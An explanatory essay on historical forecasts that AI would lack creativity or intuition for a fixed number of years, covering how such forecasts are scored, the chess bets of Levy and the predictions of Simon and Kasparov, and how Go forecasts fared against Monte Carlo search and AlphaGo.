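# Forecasts that AI will lack human creativity or intuition for a set number of years, and how they have fared

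## What these forecasts claim and how one is scored

A fixed-term forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that machines will still lack some human ability after a stated number of years. Chess players, scientists, economists and survey panels have made such forecasts since at least 1968, often about imagination, creativity or intuition. In 1997, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, the New York Times ran an article on why people would stay ahead for a long time at Go, the Chinese board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the reporter that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. Smithsonian magazine quoted the remark nearly twenty years later in *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of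 Go*.

Hut's sentence contains an ability (playing Go), a standard for having it (beating humans), a deadline (2097) and a degree of confidence ("may be"). Every fixed-term forecast has these four parts, although forecasters often leave one or two vague.

Hut's forecast is vague. "Humans" could mean a club player or the best professional alive, and the game could be even or played with a handicap. In 2013 a program called Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time champion of Japan, but it had a handicap, and according to Smithsonian magazine Ishida had not ranked among the top players for decades. Hut gave no standard for deciding whether that refuted his forecast. He needed a resolution criterion, an observable event that settles whether a forecast was right, such as a program winning an even match against a leading professional.

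His confidence is even vaguer, since "may be a hundred years" is literally compatible with any result. Hut still admitted he was wrong after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Se-dol in 2016. He wrote to the same reporter, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." The exchange is in a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

The reporter had himself claimed in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would show that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". By 2016 he no longer thought so. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not carry its skill over even to a similar game with different rules. The match settled the question about Go but left open the question about intuition, which was the reason people had picked Go as a test. Forecasts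 about intuition are hard to score because of the words they use for the ability.

### Creativity and intuition

Psychologists mostly agree on a definition of creativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), a creative product is new and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or fitting for the task. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* calls these conditions "effectiveness and originality" and describes the definition as relatively consensual, but finds two ambiguities in it.

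An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to history. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls ideas that are new to the person P-creative (psychologically new) and reserves "H-creative" for ideas that nobody in history has had before. Newton's calculus was creative in the first sense even if Leibniz developed it first. BACON, a family of programs that researchers began developing in the 1970s, found Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in data that human scientists had gathered long before. Most of what it found was new only to the program. Someone who had forecast that machines would make no scientific discoveries could call this a refutation or a mere rediscovery, depending on which kind of novelty they had in mind.

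Boden also divides creativity by how the new idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example, and so is most poetic imagery.
- Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space: a school of painting, a type of music, a theory of molecules. Rules, mostly unspoken, define the space, and the creator finds out what they allow. Boden thinks that professional artists and scientists spend the vast majority of their time doing this.
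- Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that ideas become possible which were impossible before. Chemists who took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms had no room for benzene until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed a ring.

Boden thought combination was the hardest of these for a machine, though many people would guess it is the easiest. Any program can pair up stored concepts endlessly, but picking out the pairs worth having takes the general knowledge that a person builds up over a lifetime. She was writing in 2009, when programs got their general knowledge from resources such as WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of linked words, so her ranking is a judgement about the machines of that time. It still gives some reason for caution about forecasts that assume whatever is hard for people will also be hard for machines.

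Two of her other remarks complicate any forecast with a deadline. First, there is no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it, since even a trivial rule change permits something new, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Second, people can take a long time to recognize a work's value. Van Gogh, for example, sold one painting in his lifetime. A machine could in principle produce transformational work before the deadline but get credit for it only afterwards, so a forecast scored as correct at the deadline would later turn out to be wrong.

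Intuition, in ordinary use, is quick judgement whose grounds the person judging cannot fully state. Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate and psychologist whose group worked on BACON, called it "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Medical Xpress (2013) quotes this line and gives the example of a person leaving for work who sees a cue (dark clouds), recalls what they know about it, and takes an umbrella. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Simon attributed much of expertise to recognising a very large number of cues and recalling what to do about each. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he listed the recognition of familiar cues and selective search through possible solutions among the processes by which people solve problems, and claimed that computer programs already simulated human problem solving step by step.

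If Simon is right, "AI will lack intuition for N years" is a guess about how long engineers will need to get enough patterns into a machine. The pessimists argued instead from tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot put into words or rules. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that there is no good rule of thumb for whether a Go position is strong, and that players judge one by a mixture of analysis and pattern recognition that nobody had yet managed to program. Boden makes a similar point about poetry, arguing that readers understand Macbeth's line about sleep mending a torn sleeve because they already know about knitting and worry, which somebody would have to spell out for a program.

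People's inability to state a rule prevents them from building the machine only if a programmer has to supply the rule. A system that learns patterns from examples does not need anyone to state them. Simon's account allows for this, but the argument from tacit knowledge, at least in its simple form, does not.

### Product, process, experience

"Creativity" and "intuition" can each refer to a product, a process or an experience. "Creative" may describe a poem, the thinking that led to it, or the "aha" that people report when they get an idea. "Intuition" may mean a sound snap judgement, the recognition behind it, or the feeling of knowing something without knowing why. Only products are easy to test, because judges can look at them.

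Claims about process depend on which processes count as creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews proposals that a creative process must be surprising, free of copying, spontaneous, or the work of an agent who deserves the credit, and reports no consensus. It therefore separates whether a computer could behave as if it were creative from whether one could really be creative. Arguably, several programs already behave as if they were creative. They include AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing and painting program, whose work has been exhibited at the Tate, and David Cope's EMI, which has composed in the styles of well-known composers. Whether a computer could really be creative depends on which conditions one accepts, and the encyclopedia suggests that agency may be the last one computers meet.

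Boden regards this latter question as philosophical, and she warned even her youngest readers not to expect a definitive answer in their lifetimes. No event could therefore settle a forecast that AI will not be "really" creative by a certain year. Forecasts about whether AI will experience insight are no easier to settle. Psychologists study insight by asking people how "warm" they feel as they work on a problem, and on insight problems the reported warmth jumps abruptly near the solution. A program can print the same report, but there is no agreed way to tell whether any feeling accompanies it.

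I would not conclude that product forecasts are unproblematic.

The standard definition is easy to meet. If AARON's pictures were new and had value, a claim made in 2000 that AI would lack creativity for another twenty years was arguably already false, unless the forecaster specified a higher standard.

The conditions of the test matter too. Cope found that many people dismissed EMI's compositions because a machine had made them, and some refused to listen at all. According to Boden, this was one of Cope's reasons for destroying the program's musical database in 2005. A blind evaluation, in which judges do not know whether a person or a machine made the work, removes that source of bias. How much a person contributed also matters. Karl Sims's graphics program offered twelve images at a time, and a person chose which to breed from. Cohen adjusted nothing while AARON was running, so its pictures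 come much closer to unaided output, meaning work that a system produces without a person choosing, editing or steering it. If a forecast does not specify blind judging or unaided output, people can argue about both when the deadline arrives.

### The Brier score

When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual way to mark it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

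Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that AI will not do X by the deadline, which leaves a 5% chance that it will. If AI does X, the score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. If it does not, the score is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

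| Confidence that AI will not do X | Score if AI does X | Score if AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If one of twenty forecasts made at 95% fails, the average score is 0.0475, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. With five failures it is 0.2275. With six it is 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by saying 50% every time.

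The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 80% but announces 95% can expect an average score of 0.1825 if the belief is accurate, which is worse than the 0.16 expected from announcing 80%.

One score proves little, since well-calibrated 95% forecasts still fail one time in twenty. The score also doesn't reflect how narrowly a forecast missed. Someone who in 1997 put 95% on computers failing to beat the best Go players within twenty years was wrong by about a year. They would score 0.9025, the same as someone who put 95% on computers failing to do so within a hundred years.

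Hut's forecast has no Brier score because he gave no probability. It would score 0.25 if "may be" meant 50% and 0.9025 if it meant 95%, and the scorer would have to choose between them. Most public forecasts about creativity and intuition also use words instead of probabilities.

### Deadlines, and forecasts without one

A forecast that AI will lack an ability for a set number of years can fail at any time before its deadline, but it can't be confirmed until then. Hut's forecast failed after nineteen years, whereas nobody could have confirmed it before 2097. A tally taken while many such forecasts are still pending will therefore tend to include failures before successes. The reverse is true of forecasts that AI *will* do something within a set number of years, which can succeed at any time but fail only at the deadline.

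The credit a pending forecast deserves for the years it has survived depends on when it is most likely to fail. Suppose a twenty-year forecast starts with a 5% chance of failing. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it falls to about 2.6% after ten years without a failure. If progress is speeding up and nearly all of the risk is in the last few years, the chance is still close to 5% after those ten years, so surviving them is only weak evidence for the forecast.

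A forecast's survival is also weaker evidence that it was right if nobody has tested it. Go has opponents, rules and a final score, so a strong program is soon tested against a strong player. A forecast that no machine can write a fine novel could already be false, but nobody would know until someone had a machine write one and readers judged the result.

Some well-known claims have no deadline. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a 2017 blog post from the European research project REINS, said that computers of the present kind would never write good poems, understand mathematics or mourn. Even with a deadline, only the claim about poems would be straightforward to check, because a poem is a product, while understanding is a process and mourning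 is an experience.

A forecast of "not within N years" can be confirmed once those years have passed, but no date can confirm "never". One good poem by an AI would refute the claim that AI will never write one, while more bad poems would not prove it. A scorer could add a deadline, since "never" implies "not by 2040", but it also implies "not by 2020" and "not by 2100", and the verdict may depend on which year the scorer picks. "Never" claims therefore do not belong in a record of fixed-term forecasts, however confidently people made them.

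## Chess: Levy's bets and Kasparov's forecast

Some of the earliest forecasts with a deadline expected too much of machines. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the address with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and a journal printed it the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone. He also made four predictions for the next ten years, whose wording is in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020):

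- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements.

Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years missed badly. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) dates the first program that could play like an average tournament player to about 1966, a year before his deadline. In Stewart's *Omni Interview* (1994), Simon admitted that he was off "by a factor of four" and said a computer champion would take 40 years instead of ten. That put the date at 1997, which turned out to be right. He explained that he had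 originally expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came.

Simon claimed that the other three forecasts had come true on time, with a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. But by 1994 he had loosened the one about mathematics, so that the theorem only had to be "significant" and the computer only had to prove it rather than discover it too. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, found that the forecast as originally worded had still not come true by 2002. A program had proved the Robbins conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, but a human had posed it decades earlier. Other programs had come up with interesting conjectures that they could not prove. No program had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians would call important.

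Simon's evidence for music was that he had played recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without saying what they were, and the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. This was a rough blind evaluation, but Simon picked the judges, and "interesting" is a lower standard than "considerable aesthetic value". He had also told his audience in 1957 that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by the standard he used in 1994, the forecast was already true when he made it.

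Two of the four predictions failed, and whether the other two came true depends on who is judging. Simon never accepted this. In a written exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

### Levy's bets

Another forecast that came too early led to David Levy's bet. In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of AI, in a friendly game at an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet him £500 (then $1,250) that he was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet.

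Levy would win if no computer beat him in a match within the ten years. Because the stakes were even, the bet shows only that he thought his chances were better than 50%. He recalls in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet* that he was earning £895 a year at the time, so he was probably much more confident than that.

Nobody tested Levy for most of the decade. In a passage included in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he explains that before 1977 he saw no point in a formal match because no program was good enough. In 1978 he won the bet by beating CHESS 4.7, running on a mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto. He then made a second bet, for five more years, with the computer expert Dan McCracken, and won that too.

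Levy had been even more confident in 1973. He was "tempted to speculate" that no program would gain the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, a year after he won his bet, playing the programs had changed his mind, and he was sure that a computer would in due course be a "terrifyingly good" world champion. Both remarks are in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*.

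In December 1989 Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. This was twenty-one years after McCarthy bet that a computer would beat Levy within ten. A log from the period, reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2015), records the result.

By then Levy had published an article called "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" He correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. He recounts this in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, where he also admits that a forecast he made about Go was wrong.

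Levy's forecast was impressively accurate, but there are two reasons not to make too much of it. First, guesses at the time varied so widely that someone was likely to get the year right. At the North American computer championship of 1982, participants' estimates for a computer world champion ranged from five years to never, and the programmers Dan and Kathe Spracklen said fifteen years, which also gives 1997. Second, the match was close. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and Levy's date would have been too early.

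### Kasparov's forecast

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, was asked whether any computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who was having trouble with computers. Hsu and colleagues, the Deep Thought team, reported the exchange. They had an obvious interest in telling it, but they give the place and month and published it less than three years later.

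Ten months later, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. It tied for first place with another grandmaster, Anthony Miles, who took the whole $10,000 prize because machines could not win money. Kasparov's forecast had failed with eleven years left. If he meant a match rather than a single game, it failed a year later, when Deep Thought beat Miles in an exhibition play-off.

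Kasparov's best-documented forecast came after his earlier one about grandmasters had failed. It was a stronger claim, about himself and with no deadline. In 1989 an interviewer for the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* reminded him of Larsen's defeat and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Ridiculous!" he said, in the translation that Winter gives in *Chess and Computers*. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He added that no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included "intuition and imagination", and asked whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview.

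Early results supported Kasparov. In October 1989 he easily won a two-game exhibition against an experimental version of Deep Thought. He told reporters that chess was wider than calculation and even than logic, and required "fantasy, intuition and some kind of prediction" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). In February 1996 he played Deep Blue, the machine IBM developed after hiring members of the Deep Thought team. He won 4–2, the score he had predicted, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov*.

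He lost the first game, though, and in Talks at Google (2019) he called that loss the real watershed, because after it the rest was a matter of time. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997.

In 1963, long before Kasparov's forecast, three Soviet grandmasters debated on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Winter has collected their answers, along with two others from the 1960s.

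| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri Averbakh, 1963 | In about 35 years a machine will be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters | Happened about ten years sooner |
| Vasily Smyslov, 1963 | A machine cannot play better than a man, just as a mechanical composer cannot rival human fantasy | Wrong; in 2004 he said that the computer "can outdo anyone now" |
| David Bronstein, 1963 | By 2000 there will be separate championships for men and machines | Right |
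| Al Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg, 1963 | Humans will probably keep the title "for centuries to come", unless there is a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain" | Engineers built the exception |
| Bobby Fischer, 1968 | A computer can eventually become champion | Right in substance, but he gave no date |

Horowitz and Rothenberg were closer than their "centuries" suggests, since they named the one development that would prove them wrong.

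### How search did without imagination

Deep Thought and Deep Blue chose their moves by searching through possible continuations. The method, called minimax, goes roughly like this:

1. The machine lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, and so on to a certain depth.
2. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, based on features such as the pieces left on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king.
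3. It works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, until it reaches the best move in the current position.

Each extra half-move of search depth multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, cuts that factor to about six. Hsu and colleagues report that each extra half-move added about 200 points to a program's chess rating. A machine therefore needed to be about six times faster to gain 200 points.

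This made progress in computer chess unusually easy to extrapolate. Deep Thought had a rating of about 2,550 and examined 750,000 positions a second. Deep Blue examined some 200 million, about 270 times as many, which is enough to search three half-moves deeper and gain roughly 600 points. The rule would therefore put it above 3,100, when Kasparov's rating was around 2,800. That is too high, because a player with that lead should score more than five points out of six, and Deep Blue scored three and a half. The Deep Thought team was also too optimistic. In 1990 they expected a successor to start playing in 1992 and thought its speed alone might well make it stronger than Kasparov. Still, extrapolating from speed gave the right decade without requiring any opinion about imagination.

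Kasparov argued that machines would lose because strong chess takes intuition and imagination, and they have neither. He may well have been right about what machines lacked, but he assumed that the way people play well is the only way to do it. Winter saw this problem in 1989, when he suggested that the real question might be whether computers would become so good at analysing variations that their inability to plan for the long term would be "an insignificant weakness by comparison". After the 1996 match Michie, who had backed McCarthy against Levy, wrote that Deep Blue "makes up for strategic blindness with brute-force enumeration of tactical possibilities", a remark that appears in bit-tech's *The story of artificial intelligence*.

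Some optimists had also expected the machine to play like a person. Hsu and colleagues describe an early "emulation camp", who thought chess computers should reason as humans do, and an "engineering camp", who did not care how the machine got its results. Simon and Newell's own chess program belonged to the emulation camp. It looked at few moves, chose them by responding to cues on the board, and lost to a ten-year-old. Since it was built to study how people play, that loss is weak evidence about what computers could do. The machines that eventually fulfilled Simon's forecast instead searched far more positions than any human could. Simon estimated that a grandmaster seldom considers more than a hundred.

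Deep Thought did not rely on brute force alone. Its team tuned about 120 settings in its scoring of positions to match, as closely as possible, the moves masters had chosen in 900 games against each other. The machine thus picked up some human judgement that no master had to put into words, a small, early example of learning tacit knowledge from examples. It did not capture that judgement very well, however. The team thought the tuned scoring was no worse than that of rival academic programs but still behind that of the best commercial ones.

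### Hofstadter's speculations

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument from imagination more carefully than Kasparov did. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than chess programs. They would be as moody as people, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter set no deadline, but Deep Blue refuted his forecast by becoming a champion program that could do nothing except play chess.

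In 1996, after Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realized it did not.

Hofstadter found it harder to concede music to machines. In the same book he had speculated that a program would one day write beautiful music, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. Until then, he thought, programs could produce only shallow imitations. David Cope's program EMI had no emotions, yet its imitation of Chopin shook him. In his essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—And Doing My Best Not to Flinch", he worried that music, or even the human mind, might be shallower than he had believed. In a 2023 interview he said that AI now terrified him because machines were coming to rival human thought far sooner than he had expected.

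He revised his views on both chess and music, but only the revision on music challenged his view of the mind. He could concede chess to computers because he had decided that it did not require thought, but he believed that music expressed the mind.

### Whether the match says anything about imagination

Many people concluded that Deep Blue's win taught them little about imagination. Hofstadter still thought so in 2013, saying in a profile quoted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He said this does not show how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Kasparov came to agree. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that people had hoped for a computer with human creativity and intuition but got one that was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Davis pointed out that the program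 could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

Simon thought there was a double standard. He complained to Stewart that when you tell people your computer plays good chess, they ask whether it can play hopscotch. He has a point, because people had treated chess as a test of the mind long before machines could pass it. Kasparov recalled, in remarks that Fortune (2018) reported, that people expected the day a machine beat the strongest human to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence". Yet the reply predates the defeat, so it was not simply an excuse. Seven years before the match, Hsu and colleagues wrote that, in many people's view, a successful chess machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess does not involve thinking.

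The reply is right about Deep Blue, which searched in a way no human does and could do nothing else. A stronger objection is that nobody can tell from the moves how they were chosen. During the 1997 match, Kasparov attributed one of Deep Blue's mistakes to superior intelligence, according to Business Insider. HackerNoon's *Machines That Play Post Deep Blue* includes an earlier remark of his that his own choices, mostly intuitive, and Deep Blue's, almost all computed, might agree four times out of five. In that case, he said, perhaps one should speak of "some sort of artificial intelligence". Simon equated intuition with recognition, so he had less of a difference between human and machine to explain. But even his account requires the machine to recognize something, and Deep Blue got most of its strength from calculation.

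None of this makes the forecasts correct. Kasparov had said that machines would not beat grandmasters, and they did, however they managed it. If he cared about imagination, he needed a task that a machine could not do without it, and in 1988 he had no way of knowing that chess was not such a task.

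## Go and shogi: games said to need intuition

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people who doubted machines pointed to other games in which humans still had a commanding lead. The usual examples were Go and Othello, according to a message that Hal Finney (1997) quotes in *Re: Computers and games*. When he replied in August 1997, a program had just beaten the Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games in a row. Humans still led in Go, and Piet Hut had guessed a few weeks earlier that computers might need a hundred years to beat them at it.

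Hut's reason was that programs played so badly. He told the New York Times that a reasonably intelligent person who took up Go could beat all of them within a few months. Results from the time support him. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, normally nine at most. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, reports that at the end of 1997 three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the leading program, and one of the three still won. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a test game the next August that the program Many Faces of Go started with 29 extra stones. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than $1 million for a program that could beat such trainees on equal terms. When it ended its sponsorship after 2001, programmers had claimed only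 the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

The reporter's other reason was that Go has too many possibilities for fast searching to be enough. A Go player chooses among about 200 moves per turn on average, compared with about 38 in chess. At its best, alpha-beta pruning cuts these numbers to their square roots, about 14 and 6. The extra speed that let Deep Blue search three half-moves deeper than Deep Thought would therefore have let a Go program search about two half-moves deeper. That disadvantage was not hopeless, and scoring the positions at the end of the search was a bigger problem. A chess program can roughly tell who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go has no method that simple.

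Hut was right about how weak programs were, but their weakness was little guide to how fast they would improve. Other people looking at the same programs were much less pessimistic. Finney reported that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. Hut's forecast would score better only if his "may" meant that humans had less than a 40% chance of staying ahead for a century, which is an odd reading because he added "maybe even longer".

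### Levy and the argument from shape

David Levy, who had won his chess bets and named the right year for Kasparov's defeat, was less accurate about Go. He correctly forecast that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and none did so on equal terms until October 2015. He later told people that reaching world-champion level would take until about 2035. AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol in 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), 18 or 19 years earlier than Levy had forecast.

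Levy wrote in HuffPost that strong Go players often can't say why one move is best, or why one position is better than another and by how much. They say one side has "better shape", a concept they understand but cannot explain or quantify. He asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't extract this knowledge from experts.

This is the argument from tacit knowledge, which economists also used to predict which jobs would be safe from automation. It describes Go up to 2006 quite well. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, saying that a small amount of knowledge is enough to build a strong chess program but not a strong Go program. Processors kept doubling in speed every two years, but Go programs barely benefited because their methods did not improve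 much with extra computing power.

It fails as a forecast because engineers didn't need the experts' explanations. Their programs could either evaluate positions with little knowledge of shape or learn shape from examples.

The first became practical in 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an algorithm for what is now called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from that point to the end and counts how many it wins. Programmers don't have to define what makes an unfinished position good, because a finished game of Go is easy to score. The program spends more of its games on the moves that have done best so far. More computing power now helped because it allowed more games. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a top-level professional who gave it a nine-stone handicap.

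*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) calls this disappointing. Its author, a programmer, had hoped that nobody could build a strong Go program without first working out how people think. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, had a similar expectation. ChessBase's *Forget chess* quotes him saying that a strong Go program would teach us more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would, but ChessBase thought a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably come first. For a few years after 2006, ChessBase seemed to be right.

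### The Tromp–Cook bet

One pessimistic forecast about Go came true. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, the rank at which a player counts as a strong amateur. John Tromp, a computer scientist one rank below that, thought the answers were too optimistic. He wondered whether people would repeat them with $1,000 at stake. He wrote that he "would happily bet" that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook took the bet.

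This was a much better forecast than Hut's, because it named the player, the kind of match and the date. It still left gaps, which computer-go.info describes. The terms allowed "any program on any hardware you can bring to the playing site", and in 1997 nobody could say how powerful that hardware would be. The two men agreed on a $5,000 hardware limit, then on a compromise that let Cook use a remote computer after the first two games. They also cut the match to seven games, played in London over the last four days of December 2010.

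In a forum poll of Go players, 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven chose the computer (discussed by shapenaji, 2010, in *The Shodan Go Bet*). Five picked a joke option in which Kasparov switches games to defend humanity. Tromp beat the program, Many Faces of Go, 4–0.

Tromp was somewhat lucky in his opponent. A stronger program, Zen, had already reached 3-dan on an internet Go server and should have had a good chance against him, but its author did not want it to take part. In January 2012 Tromp played Zen in a rematch, which American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced as a best-of-five. Zen won 3–1, about a year after the deadline. Tromp had also improved to about 2-dan by 2010, which made his forecast easier to fulfil, because a program only as strong as he had been in 1997 would still have lost to him.

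Tromp was right about 2010 and won the bet, and the people who had expected a 1-dan program much sooner were too optimistic. But his thirteen-year forecast held by only one year, so it is poor evidence that the skill was far beyond machines.

### Ten years away

By 2014 Go programs were beating professionals when given a head start of a few stones. That year a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Less than two years later, in October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional, 5–0 in a private match in London.

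Most of the evidence that experts generally expected a ten-year wait dates from after that match. Silver (2016), in the paper that introduced AlphaGo, called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still claimed that AlphaGo had arrived a decade before many experts thought possible. Both men worked at DeepMind, which benefits if people remember the experts as pessimistic. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, had less to gain. He told Scientific American that Go players had expected to wait "another 10 years or so", and that he had thought Fan Hui would win.

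Some earlier forecasts were more accurate. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of Deep Blue, wrote that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years, and AlphaGo beat Lee nine years later. Hsu was right about the date, but he expected the machine to work by brute force, as Deep Blue had, and that was largely wrong. Levy had correctly identified what made Go hard, but his forecast of the date was much less accurate.

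Demis Hassabis seems to have made a close forecast too. Some time after May 2012, members of a Go forum were arguing about an announcement by "Demis", evidently Hassabis, that Go would be a solved problem for AI by about 2016. Matthews, in *Go and AI*, took this to mean that AI would reach the level in Go that Deep Blue had reached in chess, and reminded the others that Demis knew something about traditional games. If Hassabis was the forecaster, his accuracy is less impressive because he ran the company that made the forecast come true.

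Forecasts made only weeks ahead also did badly. In January 2016, with the Fan Hui result public and the match against Lee due in March, both Schaeffer and Fotland predicted that Lee would win, and Lee was confident too. They had good reason, since Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, the highest rank, and Fan had won two of five faster informal games against AlphaGo, as University of Alberta's *computer go* records. But AlphaGo had kept improving since it played Fan in October, and it beat Lee 4–1.

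### How AlphaGo learned shape

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks, programs containing millions of adjustable connections that training tunes on examples. It worked like this:

1. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million moves from games between human experts. Given a position, the network learned to predict which move an expert would play. The team called this the policy network.
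2. A copy of the policy network played many games against versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, so the copy learned to win rather than to imitate.
3. The team used these self-play games to train a second network, the value network. Given a position, it estimated which side would go on to win.
4. In a match, AlphaGo searched ahead using both networks. At each step of the search it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result the move has had so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves an expert might play and relies more on results as it goes on.
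5. On reaching a new position, the search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. After many thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

The expert players' moves reflected their sense of shape, and AlphaGo's networks learned enough of it from those moves that nobody had to define it explicitly. Deep Thought's team had done something similar on a small scale with the moves of chess masters.

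The method was not a surprising invention either. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in the algorithms, which ran on fairly standard hardware. Levy blamed his mistake on not foreseeing that Hassabis, "a genius games player", would take up Go. But Facebook researchers were already combining a neural network with search in the same way, and MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook’s AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that humans might be about to lose their lead. Facebook's program was only as good as a strong amateur, so DeepMind may well have brought the date forward by some years, though it's hard to believe it did so by nineteen.

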